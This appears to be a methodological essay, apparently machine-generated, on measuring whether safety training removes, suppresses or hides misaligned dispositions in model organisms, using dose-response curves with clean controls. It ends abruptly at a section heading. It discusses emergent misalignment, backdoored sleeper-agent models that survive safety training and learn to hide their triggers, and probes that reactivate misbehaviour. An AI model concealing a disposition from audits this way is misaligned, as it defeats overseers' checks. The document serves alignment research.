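# Comparing elicitation dose-response curves between safety-trained and control models

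## The question and the curve

In safety training, developers try to stop a language model from doing things they do not want, either by fine-tuning it on a chosen set of good answers or by rewarding good answers and penalising bad ones. If nobody knew the model's dispositions beforehand, it is hard to establish whether this removes an unwanted one or only keeps it from showing. Researchers therefore create model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to show a particular misaligned behaviour, meaning one that goes against what their developers intend. They can then study the behaviour and try to get rid of it. Evan Hubinger of the AI company Anthropic, in *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*, likens this to mouse studies, in which researchers produce an example of a disease in the laboratory and then try to understand it. He and his colleagues had argued for the approach in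 *Model Organisms of Misalignment* because there was almost no strong empirical evidence for the failures that worried them most, such as AI systems that deceive the people who train them.

He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, made one such organism by fine-tuning GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, on 6,000 programming requests whose answers contained security holes. The model then misbehaved far outside programming. For example, it suggested expired medications to a user who complained of boredom. Researchers call this spread from a narrow flaw to general misbehavior emergent misalignment. A second model, acting as judge, marked 29.5% of the fine-tuned model's answers to open-ended questions as misaligned. Safety training on 500 questions with safe answers reduced the rate to 3.8%.

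This kind of experiment compares three versions of a model. The untreated organism is the model organism before any safety training, here the one at 29.5%. The safety-trained organism is the same model after training meant to remove the behaviour. The clean control is a model of the same origin that was never trained to misbehave, here the unmodified GPT-OSS-20B.

### Removed, suppressed or concealed

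A rate of 3.8% is compatible with very different effects of safety training on the organism. The training may have removed the disposition, in which case making the model misbehave again should take about as much work as making a clean control misbehave for the first time. It may have suppressed the disposition, so that its source is still in the weights but the model is much less likely to act on it, and moderate pressure will bring the behaviour back. Or it may have taught the model to hide the disposition, so that the model behaves well in the circumstances that training covered and still misbehaves in others.

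Suppression has been observed in experiments. In *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) trained models on misaligned data for varying lengths of time, then on benign data until their scores were back near the starting level. When they gave the models the misaligned data again, misalignment returned faster in those with the longer first exposure, although all of them had looked about equally well behaved just before. They advise against auditing alignment by behaviour alone.

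The best-known evidence for concealment comes from "Sleeper Agents", a 2024 paper by Hubinger and colleagues on models with a backdoor, a harmful behaviour that stays dormant until a particular trigger appears in the prompt. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the behaviour persisted through ordinary safety fine-tuning and through adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that provoke the bad behaviour and train against them. In some cases, adversarial training taught the models to recognise their triggers better and so hide the behaviour more effectively. More pressure should eventually expose a suppressed disposition, but a concealed one may appear only in the right circumstances, so a strong probe without the trigger can miss it.

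Further training sometimes makes misalignment worse, too. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes model organisms that received additional training on labels produced by methods that reward consistency. Some of these methods reduced emergent misalignment in about three quarters of runs, but sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) fell in only 12 to 42% of runs, depending on the method. Ordinary testing can reveal that a behavior has worsened, but removal, suppression and concealment can all look the same in those tests.

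### Why one strong probe does not decide

The natural next step is to use an elicitation probe, an intervention meant to bring out a behaviour that a model does not show by default. A strong enough probe can also produce misbehaviour in a model that had no tendency towards it, so bringing the misbehaviour back does not show that it was there all along.

He and colleagues fine-tuned their safety-trained organisms again on up to 18,000 examples of insecure code. One organism, which had been safety-trained to recognise its own text, went from 5.2% misaligned answers to 25.7%, close to the untreated organism's 29.5%. The same fine-tuning took the model that the paper labels "Base" from 1.5% to 26.5%. That model is almost certainly the clean control, since its alignment score before the new fine-tuning matches the one given for the original GPT-OSS-20B, although a companion table uses the label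 "Base organism". If so, 18,000 examples of insecure code produce about as much misbehaviour in a model never before trained to misbehave, and the 25.7% is no evidence that any misaligned disposition survived the safety training.

It is not evidence of removal either, because a probe can be strong enough to overwhelm any differences left by the models' histories. The organism that had been through ordinary safety fine-tuning could be misread in a different way. Its rise from 3.8% to 14.8% looks like a relapse only if one ignores the control, which ended more than ten points higher.

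This is not unique to fine-tuning. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports an experiment with steering vectors, which are directions in a model's internal activity that an experimenter can add while the model writes. Vectors extracted from models trained on insecure code made a target model misbehave without any change to its weights, and at higher rates than the insecure-code models themselves. Vectors extracted in the same way from models trained on secure code had no comparable effect. The secure-code vector is a sham dose, a probe of the same size with the relevant content removed. A sham dose helps test whether an effect comes from the content or would follow from any disturbance, while a clean control helps test whether the effect reflects one model's training or would appear in any model given the same content. Both comparisons require a matched probe budget,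 meaning the same probe material, strength and search effort on every model.

### Dose and the curve

The remedy is to apply the probe at increasing strength, or dose, to both the safety-trained organism and the control, and compare their responses over the whole range. With examples in the prompt, the dose is the number of sample exchanges showing the misbehaviour that the experimenter places before the question. With a prefill, the experimenter writes the opening of a misbehaving answer for the model to continue, and the dose is the length of that opening in tokens. With steering, the dose is the coefficient by which the experimenter multiplies the vector before adding it to the model's activations. With renewed fine-tuning, it is the number of training steps or examples.

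Plotted against dose, the rate of misbehaviour often traces an S: flat at first, then rising, then flat again. A formula with four parameters describes this shape:

p(d) = floor + (plateau − floor) / (1 + (midpoint/d)^slope)

Here p(d) is the proportion of answers that show the misbehaviour at dose d. The floor is the rate at zero dose, which can be above zero even in a model without bad training. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had never trained to refuse harmful requests scored 7% on the misalignment test before any fine-tuning on incorrect answers. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) also cautions that supposedly clean controls are not always clean. The plateau is the rate the curve levels off at as the dose rises. The midpoint dose is the dose at which the curve is halfway between floor and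 plateau, because the denominator there is 2 whatever the slope. The slope determines how abruptly the curve rises. To get from a tenth of the way up to nine tenths, the dose must grow by a factor of 81^(1/slope), which is 81-fold at a slope of 1 and ninefold at a slope of 2.

A safety-trained organism's curve can differ from the control's in any of these parameters. The table gives invented figures for renewed fine-tuning. The control has a floor of 2%, a plateau of 42%, a midpoint of 1,000 examples and a slope of 1, and each other row changes one parameter.

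| Curve | 100 examples | 1,000 examples | 10,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean control | 5.6% | 22.0% | 38.4% |
| Leftward shift (midpoint 250) | 13.4% | 34.0% | 41.0% |
| Steeper slope (slope 2) | 2.4% | 22.0% | 41.6% |
| Higher plateau (plateau 62%) | 7.5% | 32.0% | 56.5% |

A leftward shift means that the safety-trained organism reaches a given rate at a lower dose than the control. On a logarithmic dose axis, the curve moves left and keeps its shape. The size of the shift is the dose ratio, which is the dose the control needs for a given rate divided by the dose the safety-trained organism needs. The ratio is 4 in this example, and any ratio above 1 is a leftward shift. With a steeper slope, the organism has a lower rate than the control at low doses, overtakes it near the midpoint, and goes from its lowest to its highest rate over a narrower range of doses. With a higher plateau,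 the two curves may start out close together, but the gap widens as the dose increases, and no dose is high enough for the control to catch up.

If an experimenter had tested only at 1,000 examples, the leftward shift would have shown as 34% and the higher plateau as 32%, a difference few experiments could detect, and the steeper slope would not have shown at all. Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, encountered this problem in real data when comparing the effect of steering on a model in plain chat with its effect on the same model as an agent, using tools over several turns. In all five comparisons that could be scored, the ratio of the two effects was above 1 at one steering strength and below 1 at another, so whether the agent setting seemed to strengthen or weaken the steering depended on which strength was tested.

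The onset dose is the smallest tested dose at which misbehaviour rises above a threshold fixed in advance. It is useful when there is too little data for a whole curve. The area between curves is the difference between two curves summed over a stated range of doses. A saturating dose is one so strong that all the compared models respond alike. In the table, the shifted curve and the control are only 2.6 points apart at 10,000 examples, and they would be a fraction of a point apart at 100,000.

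The formula only describes the data, and it can fit badly. It assumes that misbehaviour never declines as the dose grows, but a strong enough disturbance can make a model's output incoherent, and misbehaviour then falls. In one of Pinto's cases the response rose to 0.995 at a steering strength of 30 and dropped to about zero at 43, where the text had become incoherent. The fitting procedure still returned a midpoint of 37.1, which lay beyond the point of collapse and suggested a large shift in the wrong direction. Estimating the parameters therefore includes deciding whether they should be estimated at all.

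### Relative potency and savings

The curve and the dose ratio both come from bioassay, the measurement of a substance's strength by its effect on living cells or animals. Because cells respond differently from one day and one laboratory to the next, analysts test a sample of each batch alongside a reference standard and compare the two curves. *The First WHO International Standard for Harmonizing the Biological Activity of Bevacizumab*, on a standard for an antibody drug, writes the four-parameter curve in terms of the upper asymptote (the plateau), the distance between the asymptotes, a slope factor and the concentration that gives half the effect. This form can be rearranged into the formula above. *Protocol to Assess the Biological Activity of Insulin Glargine, Insulin Lispro* calculates relative potency as the midpoint of the standard divided by the midpoint of the sample, times 100.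 With the clean control as the standard and the safety-trained organism as the sample, this is the dose ratio as a percentage.

In bioassay, analysts must establish parallelism before calculating relative potency, meaning that the two curves have the same slope and asymptotes and differ only in position. *Development of an In Vitro Test Method*, on a whooping-cough vaccine component, treats a formal check of parallelism as a prerequisite for reporting a relative potency. The invented figures illustrate why. The control never exceeds 42%, so no dose makes it match an organism that misbehaves half the time, and at lower rates the ratio changes with the rate one picks.

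The condition is also harder to count on with language models. A bioassay applies two preparations of what should be the same active substance to the same kind of cell, so there is reason to expect parallel curves. A comparison of organisms applies one probe to two models with different training. Nothing guarantees that one model's curve will be a shifted copy of the other's, so parallelism has to be found in the data rather than assumed.

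The idea that a leftward shift might be a trace of the past has another source, in the psychology of memory. Hermann Ebbinghaus, in a monograph of 1885, learned lists of nonsense syllables by heart, waited, and timed how long it took him to learn them again. He expressed the result as savings, which Murre and Chessa (2022), in *Why Ebbinghaus’ savings method from 1885 is a very ‘pure’ measure*, write as

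savings = (L − L_t) / L

where L is the time the first learning took and L_t the time that relearning took after a delay t. Savings of 0 mean that relearning took as long as learning, and savings of 1 mean that nothing needed relearning. A list that Ebbinghaus could no longer recite might still cost him less the next time. He also varied the amount of first learning. A set of lists that he had not studied the day before took 1,270 seconds to learn; after 32 repetitions on the previous day it took 863, and after 64 it took 454. Murre and Dros (2015), in *Replication and Analysis of Ebbinghaus’ Forgetting Curve*, had one subject spend 70 hours learning and relearning lists at delays from 20 minutes to 31 days, and obtained results similar to his.

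If L is the dose that the control needs and L_t the dose that the safety-trained organism needs, savings equal 1 minus 1 divided by the dose ratio, so the two measures carry the same information. Ebbinghaus's savings after a day, 0.337, correspond to a ratio of about 1.5. Murre and Chessa also review the objections that led psychologists to drop the savings measure, one of which applies directly to models. People get better at learning nonsense syllables in general, so some of the time saved on a second attempt may be unrelated to the particular list. Likewise, a model that has been through several rounds of fine-tuning could differ from a fresh one for reasons unrelated to misalignment.

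Researchers have since applied the savings test to neural networks. *Lost but not erased* (2026) tests speech models trained on one language and then another. It counts the training steps they need to reach a set accuracy in the "forgotten" language, and finds that earlier exposure gives an advantage. For misalignment, the test can be misleading. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) put models through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment, and found that the apparent speed of realignment largely disappeared after controlling for the length of the responses in the training data.

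A model can learn a skill quickly without having learned it before. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, trained chess models while withholding the training signal for every position in which the side to move is in check. When they restored the signal, the models learned to answer a check with less than 1% of the data that a model starting from nothing needs, or 3 to 7.5% if one counts the steps that restarted the training process. The rest of their chess training had prepared them for a skill they had never been taught. They needed 2.4 to 16 times as much data to learn an arbitrary rule of equal difficulty, made by scrambling the labels of the moves, as to learn the real one. If the experimenters had compared these models only with an untrained network, the faster learning would have looked like memory. A clean control,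 which has had all the same general training and none of the specific kind, could separate the effect of memory from that of general training.

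## Choosing the models and matching the probe budget

A clean control has had neither the bad training nor the safety training that the safety-trained organism received. Safety training may change how a model responds to a probe even when there was no bad behavior to remove, for instance by making the model slower to pick up bad habits from new data. To separate the effects of the two kinds of training, an experimenter needs a fourth model, the safety-trained control, which is the clean control after the same safety training.

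### What each comparison answers

| Models compared | Question |
|---|---|
| Untreated organism and clean control | Does the probe respond to the disposition, and how strongly? |
| Untreated and safety-trained organism | How much harder is it to bring the behaviour out after safety training? |
| Clean control and safety-trained control | How much does safety training change a model that had nothing to remove? |
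| Safety-trained organism and safety-trained control | Does any trace of the bad training remain? |
| Safety-trained organism and clean control | Is the repaired model easier to corrupt than one that never needed repair? |

The remaining pair, the untreated organism and the safety-trained control, differ in both respects, so a gap between them could come from either difference or both. The main test of whether safety training removed the disposition is to compare the safety-trained organism with the safety-trained control, because both had the same safety training and only the organism had the disposition beforehand.

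The reactivation results of He and colleagues show why a safety-trained control is needed. At the largest dose of insecure code, the presumed clean control gave misaligned answers 26.5% of the time. The organism with ordinary safety fine-tuning ended well below that, and another, safety-trained by reinforcement learning, reached only 6.3%. Their own method, PEARL, which also trains the model to recover from the opening of a misaligned answer, kept the rate under 2% at every dose. Removing a disposition can at best turn the organism into a model that never had it, so removal can't explain rates below the clean control's. The rest of the drop presumably comes from a resistance to insecure code that the same training would have given any model. Strong resistance could also hide a disposition that is still there, and only a safety-trained control would show how much resistance to expect.

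Testing the untreated organism is useful even though it is already known to misbehave. A probe that doesn't work gives flat curves for the other three models, which look as if the misbehavior was removed. If the untreated organism does not respond either, the fault is probably in the probe. Fine-tuning does not always induce much misalignment, though. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on thirteen datasets that induce emergent misalignment. One of them, Qwen3.8-27B, shifted by an average of only 0.001 on a scale where 1 is the worst possible result. They suspect that their adapters, small sets of extra weights trained in place of the full model, reached too little of its unusual architecture.

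Unlearning research, which tries to make a model forget selected material, also needs clean controls. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) points out that fine-tuning a model on related subjects may teach it some of that material, even if the model has never seen the material itself.

### The difference-in-differences

The four models together allow a calculation known in economics as a difference-in-differences. Call the midpoint doses M_C for the clean control, M_CS for the safety-trained control, M_U for the untreated organism and M_S for the safety-trained organism. Then

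specific effect = (M_S / M_U) ÷ (M_CS / M_C)

The left-hand ratio is the factor by which safety training raised the dose the organism needs, and the right-hand ratio is the same factor for a clean model. Both ratios become differences on a logarithmic dose axis, hence the name.

Suppose the clean control has a midpoint of 1,000 examples of renewed fine-tuning and the untreated organism has a midpoint of 125, so the organism needs one-eighth the dose. Suppose also that safety training raises the clean control's midpoint to 2,000. If the safety-trained organism's midpoint is 250, safety training has doubled the dose for both models, so the specific effect is 1 and the disposition is unchanged. If its midpoint is 1,000, it matches the original clean control, and anyone without the safety-trained control would report complete removal. But the organism's dose rose eightfold while the clean model's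 doubled, so the specific effect is 4 and a twofold leftward shift remains. The specific effect reaches 8, which cancels the organism's original eightfold disadvantage, only when the organism's midpoint is 2,000.

*Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) explains what this kind of calculation assumes. It studies a model that scores well at predicting past events because it saw the outcomes during training, and the control is a second model that had not seen them. The control need not be as capable as the target, because differences in level cancel, but it must respond in the same way to whatever else is changing. For organisms, the corresponding assumption is that safety training would change a clean model's general response to the probe by the same factor as it changes the organism's. No experiment can observe this directly, but the experimenter can partly check it by probing all four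 models for an unrelated behaviour that none of them was trained to show. If safety training changes the organism's and the control's responses by different factors there, the calculation is suspect.

Doing the sum on rates instead of doses invites a further error. Ordinary safety fine-tuning lowered the zero-dose rate of He and colleagues' organism by 25.7 points. A control that starts at 1.5% can fall by 1.5 points at most, so the difference-in-differences credits at least 24.2 points to a specific effect, simply because the control had nowhere to go. Domingues and colleagues correct for the opposite problem, a behaviour with little room to rise, by dividing each rise by the distance left to 100%:

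shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

They needed this for deception, which their models already showed at rates of 0.46 to 0.70 before any bad training. An untreated organism that misbehaves often at zero dose may have no clear midpoint, in which case the experimenter has to fall back on comparing the safety-trained organism with the safety-trained control.

### What to match before probing

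The models should start from similar zero-dose rates, and a clean control need not start lowest. He et al. built another organism that followed planted hints to wrong answers on multiple-choice questions, and measured how often a hint flipped an answer the model otherwise got right. On GPT-OSS-20B, the rate was 70.3% for the organism, 26.1% for the unmodified model, and 5.9% for the organism after safety fine-tuning. The clean control therefore started about 20 percentage points above the safety-trained model. Unlike a safety-trained control, it had never been taught to ignore hints.

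Organisms with a trigger have two zero-dose rates to match. *How to train your model organism* (2026) defines one as the share of triggered prompts on which the model shows the behaviour, and the other as the same share after removing the trigger from those prompts. An organism may have learned to misbehave regardless of the trigger, which the rate on triggered prompts alone would not reveal.

A match on one questionnaire can also hide large differences. Domingues and colleagues scored their fine-tuned models on the eight open-ended questions that most work on emergent misalignment uses, and separately on eight kinds of misbehaviour such as deception and discrimination. Among 1,317 pairs of models with identical scores on the questions, the median gap on the behaviour where each pair differed most was 0.28, four times what resampling the test items would produce. Small gaps usually remain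 after matching, and *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) suggests training organisms at several matched levels of the behaviour to isolate the effect of these gaps.

The models should be matched on general capability because a broken model can look safe. He and colleagues tried gradient ascent, which trains a model to make its old bad answers less likely, on the smaller Qwen3-4B. The hint-following rate dropped to 0.6%, the lowest of any method, but accuracy on questions with hints was 0.7%, so the model rarely gave either the right answer or the planted one. They note that gradient ascent also damaged coherence in GPT-OSS-20B, and that renewed fine-tuning on the organism's data restored normal ability. In such a case, the curve rises partly because the probe is repairing the model. Domingues and colleagues flag any model that loses more than five points on average across tests of knowledge,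 arithmetic and instruction following while its misalignment rises. Two of their eight models lost that much, including the one with the largest shift.

How easily a model can be trained further is the hardest property to match, because ordinary tests do not measure it. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) made six branches from one partly trained copy of OLMo-2-1B, a small open model, and trained each on a further 500 million tokens of a single kind of text. One branch was trained on ordinary web pages, and another on safety text, which consisted of harmful scenarios with unsafe drafts and critiques of them. After the same supervised fine-tuning, all six were within about one point of each other on refusing harmful requests, following instructions and general ability. The safety-text branch refused no more than the web-text branch.

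Lu and colleagues then gave every branch the same further training on helpfulness data, using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two answers. The web-text branch lost 32.2 points of refusal and the safety-text branch 24.0, averaged over three runs. On one of the three sets of harmful requests, the losses were 51.9 and 35.7 points. When Lu and colleagues replaced DPO with reinforcement learning on finding greatest common divisors, the two branches learned the arithmetic about equally well (59.4% and 58.7% correct), but the web-text branch lost 16.9 points of refusal and the safety-text branch 6.1.

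The two models looked the same at zero dose and then diverged. Neither had been trained to misbehave, so the difference came only from their training histories. In a study of model organisms, the same pattern would be mistaken for evidence that a disposition had survived. The arithmetic result also shows that testing how fast two models learn a neutral task, though worth doing, would not have revealed this problem. The size of the effect may not carry over to large models. The experiment used a model of about a billion parameters, and the gap shrank to about half a point when the 500 million tokens came after about four trillion others.

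The order of training also mattered. When Lu and colleagues trained two branches on the same web text and safety text in opposite orders, the branch trained on the safety text last lost 2.6, 25.2 and 34.8 points on the three sets of requests, while the branch trained on it first lost 12.7, 44.2 and 50.7. Controls should therefore go through the same stages in the same order as the organism, with a harmless stand-in for the bad training. Domingues and colleagues built such controls for twelve of their thirteen datasets by fine-tuning a second copy of the model on the same prompts with good answers, using the same settings and random seed. These controls showed almost no shift towards misalignment. A control built this way has not been trained to misbehave, and it has had as much fine-tuning as the organism.

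### The same budget for every model

A matched probe budget holds constant everything that could make a probe stronger for one model than for another. For renewed fine-tuning, each model gets the same examples in the same order, the same optimiser (the rule that turns errors into weight changes), learning rate, batch size and number of steps, and the same set of random seeds. For probes in the prompt, each model gets the same examples or opening text, word for word. In both cases, the experimenter also draws the same number of answers from each model at the same temperature, which controls how random the answers are. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) keeps its relearning test identical for all models "so that only the starting checkpoint differs", a condition that any matched budget should meet.

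The training before the probe needs the same care, because an undertrained control can badly mislead. In *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026), the control trained on 250 clean examples in a single pass, a twentieth of the training the other models got. It scored 0.560 for keeping a desired trait, where a model trained on the full clean set scored 1.000. When the experimenters repeated the same 250 examples until the number of updates matched, the score rose to 0.910. Most of the shortfall therefore came from too few training steps rather than too little clean data.

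Even when the number of examples and steps is matched, the examples can differ in surface features such as length. In Rao and colleagues' experiments, a difference in response length accounted for much of the fast realignment and also made it look durable. The safe financial advice was much longer than the risky advice, and a model trained on the safe advice stayed aligned through a second round of risky advice. When the answers were of similar length, the second round misaligned the model again. An organism that learned its good behaviour from long answers and is probed with short ones may be responding to the length.

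### One probe for all, or one for each

A matched budget can mean giving every model the same probe or searching equally hard for the best probe against each. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) argues for the first approach. It fine-tunes every model on the same 50 documents for at most 500 steps, because it holds that a relearning test should use few resources and measure how easily the forgotten behaviour returns. The developers did not vary the strength of this attack. They acknowledge that a stronger one would recover more from every model, and they make claims only about how the models rank.

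Which safety-training method looks more robust can also depend on the strength of the elicitation. In He and colleagues' hint-following experiment on Qwen3-4B, the model organisms safety-trained with PEARL and with ordinary fine-tuning both followed hints about 7.5% of the time after 500 reactivation examples. After 2,000, the organism trained with ordinary fine-tuning had resisted reactivation better.

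Using the same probe on every model makes the model it suits least look more resistant to elicitation than it is. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* compares a model that had unlearned from multiple-choice questions with one that had unlearned from running text, and relearning worked very differently depending on the format of the material. Probe settings can have the same effect, because a learning rate chosen on one model may be too low for another. If an experimenter adjusts a probe until it brings the behaviour back in the safety-trained organism, then applies it unchanged to the controls, the safety-trained organism's curve will be shifted left relative to theirs.

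Searching separately for each model avoids this, and it also measures how much misbehaviour a determined attacker could get out of each model, which a fixed probe cannot do. The search introduces its own bias, because the best of twenty noisy attempts is partly luck, and more so for a model whose results vary more. The experimenter should therefore choose the probe on one set of questions and measure its effect on another. Separate tuning can also make the dose ratio meaningless. If the organism responds best at one learning rate and the control at a tenth of it, 1,000 steps are different doses for the two models. A fixed probe is thus better for drawing curves. Tuned probes can then test whether a difference in plateau, which does not depend on the dose ratio, holds up against the strongest attack on each model.

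### Laying out the doses

Every curve starts with a zero dose, sampled and judged in the same way as the other doses. The threshold for an onset dose should be a rise above the model's own zero-dose result, as in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, because a fixed level would favour whichever model started lower.

The useful range of doses has to come from a pilot. In the relearning experiments of *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026), learning rates that were too small recovered nothing and those that were too large destroyed the model, so only the middle of the range was informative. The optimiser mattered even more, and three of the five settings tried did not work as attacks. With plain stochastic gradient descent, for example, no model recovered anything. A pilot on the clean control and the untreated organism will find the range without tuning the probe to the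 model under test.

Within that range, doses should be evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* measures recovery after 0, 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 steps. Eight equally spaced measurements over the same range would put the first non-zero dose at about nine steps, so any model that had recovered by then would appear to have recovered immediately. Doubling the dose each time also suits the dose ratio, because a twofold leftward shift moves the curve by exactly one grid point.

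Sham doses belong on the same grid as the real ones, using a random vector of the same size for steering and unrelated data for fine-tuning. In He and colleagues' hint-following experiment on GPT-OSS-20B, 6,000 examples of ordinary reasoning raised the hint-following rate of the organism with ordinary safety fine-tuning from 5.9% to 11.1%. The rate reached 35.5% after 2,000 examples of following hints. Some of the behaviour therefore returned without any relevant training data, and without the sham we would have attributed the whole increase to the hint examples.

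Unrelated data is not always harmless. *Position* (2026), a critique of the evidence for claims about misalignment, reports that fine-tuning on aesthetic preferences produced misaligned answers at a rate of 5.88%, and fine-tuning on scatological preferences at a rate of 4.52%. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, tested something closer to a sham. They had Llama-3.2-1B answer the questions in two general-purpose datasets, then fine-tuned it on its own answers. It became only slightly more willing to fulfil harmful requests than before, and remained much less willing than a copy trained on the human-written answers. On one dataset, it was less willing after the first pass than before fine-tuning. Most of the damage from the human-written data therefore came from the content being new, and little from the fine-tuning procedure.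 An experiment can use both kinds of sham, the model's own answers to isolate the effect of the procedure and unrelated human text to isolate the effect of new content.

A sham of equal size may still differ in strength. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) reports that fine-tuning attacks did the most damage at learning rates between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵ with harmful data, but between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶ with benign data. At a single shared learning rate, one may work well and the other hardly at all, so the pilot should cover the sham too.

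### What to measure

The most common outcome measure is the rate of misaligned answers in a sample. The experimenter draws many answers to each question, and a judge model scores each from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if its alignment score is below 30 and its coherence score is at least 50. This rate is easy to understand and measures what the model does, but it is coarse. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* found that the judge used only about ten different alignment scores, so the rate mostly counted how often it wrote one particular number. Averaging the judge's scores avoids the cut-off at 30 but still relies on those few values. Domingues and colleagues get a finer measure by averaging all possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each, instead of taking the single score it writes.

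An experimenter can also skip sampling and compute how probable the model finds a fixed answer. For each question there is one misaligned and one aligned answer of similar length, and the measure is

margin = mean log p(misaligned answer) − mean log p(aligned answer)

The margin has no sampling noise and can move before any misaligned answer appears, which makes it attractive at low doses, where sampled rates are unreliable. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, with 400 answers per model, the rate of misaligned answers was 1.8 to 5.2% after training on insecure code and 4.5 to 8.0% after training on the same kind of code presented as teaching material. The teaching material should do less harm, so these rates are in the opposite order from what was expected.

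But log-probabilities are sensitive to much else. In the same paper, fine-tuning on a mixture of bad data from four domains raised the log-probability of the misaligned answers by 128.2 nats (units of natural logarithm), and fine-tuning on a benign mixture of the same size raised it by 115.2. Most of the rise therefore had nothing to do with misalignment, since the judge found 26.9% of the first model's answers misaligned and 1.0% of the second's. The choice of formula can even change the sign of a result. Training on the four domains together raised the log-probability of the misaligned answers by 12.6 nats more than four separately trained adapters did in total, but it raised the full margin by 9.2 nats less, because training also made the aligned answers more probable.

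Another difficulty is where the fixed answers come from. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tests three organisms trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice, which gave misaligned answers 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of the time. On ten pairs of fixed answers held back for validation, the average shift towards the misaligned answer was nearly the same for all three (0.290, 0.296 and 0.290), even though the financial organism gave misaligned answers more often. The medical organism had written all the fixed answers. Answers written by one organism measure how far a model has moved towards that organism's style, which is a problem if the controls would misbehave in a different one. The sampled rate is therefore the better main outcome for dose-response curves, though the margin can help at low doses if the sham doses are scored in the same way.

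### What the coherence filter removes

The coherence threshold stops gibberish from counting as misalignment, but it also removes incoherent answers from the denominator of the misalignment rate. *Position* drew 150 answers to each of eight questions, 1,200 in all, from each of its two benign fine-tunes. The model trained on aesthetic preferences gave 918 coherent answers, 54 of them misaligned, and the model trained on scatological ones gave 1,039, 47 of them misaligned. The published rates, 5.88% and 4.52%, differ by 1.36 points. Dividing by all 1,200 answers gives 4.50% and 3.92%, a difference of 0.58 points. More than half of the published gap therefore comes from the aesthetic model giving more incoherent answers.

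The coherence filter distorts the curve most at high doses, where models stop answering coherently. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports a steering experiment in which misalignment rose with dose to 45.4%. At the next dose up, the share of answers that were both coherent and misaligned fell because few answers were coherent, but 87% of the coherent ones were misaligned. The curve therefore collapses if the denominator is all answers, but climbs towards its plateau if it is only the coherent ones.

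Refusals raise the same question. Before counting misaligned answers, *Conditional misalignment* (2026) first removes those that a judge classes as code or recipes, in experiments where the training data would make such answers likely. It then removes answers with coherence of 50 or less (99 in one variant), and finally those with no numerical alignment score, which include refusals. Domingues and colleagues keep refusals in the denominator wherever refusing is the right response, such as when the request is for dangerous content. Suppose a safety-trained organism refuses 40 of 100 harmful requests and answers 6 harmfully. Its rate is 6% with refusals included and 10% without them, so excluding refusals penalises the model for doing what safety training taught it to do. The safest practice is to publish how many answers were misaligned, aligned, incoherent or refusals for every model and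 dose, so that anyone can recompute the curve with another denominator.

### How much repeated runs differ

Even with identical data and settings, fine-tuning the same model twice gives different results. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned two models on each of two harmless datasets, five times each with different random seeds, and tested them on 440 harmful requests. In the most extreme case, Llama-3.2-1B after four passes through one dataset, the model fulfilled between 73% and 82% of the requests depending on the seed. This nine-point range is not much smaller than the 11.7-point gap that He and colleagues found, after 18,000 examples, between the clean control and the organism with ordinary safety fine-tuning.

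Some of the spread comes from sampling the answers. When Fraser and colleagues tested a single fine-tuned model five times, its results varied, generally by more than the original model's. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), the largest difference between models trained on different learning schedules shrank steadily as the number of test answers grew, so part of the apparent effect of training came from testing too few answers. But more answers will not remove the variation between training runs. Domingues and colleagues trained each model once on each dataset and calculated margins of error by resampling their test questions. They warn that these margins understate the uncertainty because they leave out differences between training runs.

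Each of the four models therefore needs several runs. Checkpoints from a single run do not count as separate runs, because a run that starts badly tends to stay bad. The controls need as many repeats as the organisms. He and colleagues report three seeds for each safety-training method in their hint-following experiment but a single result for the unmodified model and the untreated organism, so part of any gap between the safety-trained models and these baselines could be due to chance in the baseline results.

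Using the same seeds for the models being compared also gives a more precise comparison from the same number of repeats. In Lu and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiment, the loss of refusal had a standard deviation across three seeds of 2.8 points for the web-text branch and 3.3 for the safety-text branch. If the two had varied independently, the difference between them would have had a standard deviation of about 4.3. Compared seed by seed, it was 1.0, which suggests that most of the variation came from seeds that affected both branches similarly.

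## Estimating a shift, a slope and a plateau

*Analysis of Biological Assays*, guidance from the United States Pharmacopeia (USP), which sets quality standards for medicines, recommends that analysts first fit the dose-response curves without assuming that they have the same shape. Analysts then check whether the shapes are similar enough. They refit the curves with one common shape and report a single relative potency only after this check. Fitting a curve to each model's elicitation rates and immediately dividing one midpoint by the other would skip the check.

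The same order suits language models. The experimenter plots the raw rates, fits all the models together, and checks whether the curves are parallel. If they are, the experimenter reports one dose ratio. If not, the experimenter reports the dose at which each model reaches several stated rates. Skipping the joint fit and the check for parallel curves is risky because fitting software returns a midpoint for almost any data, so the experimenter can usually compute a dose ratio even when the curves are not parallel.

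### Looking at the raw rates

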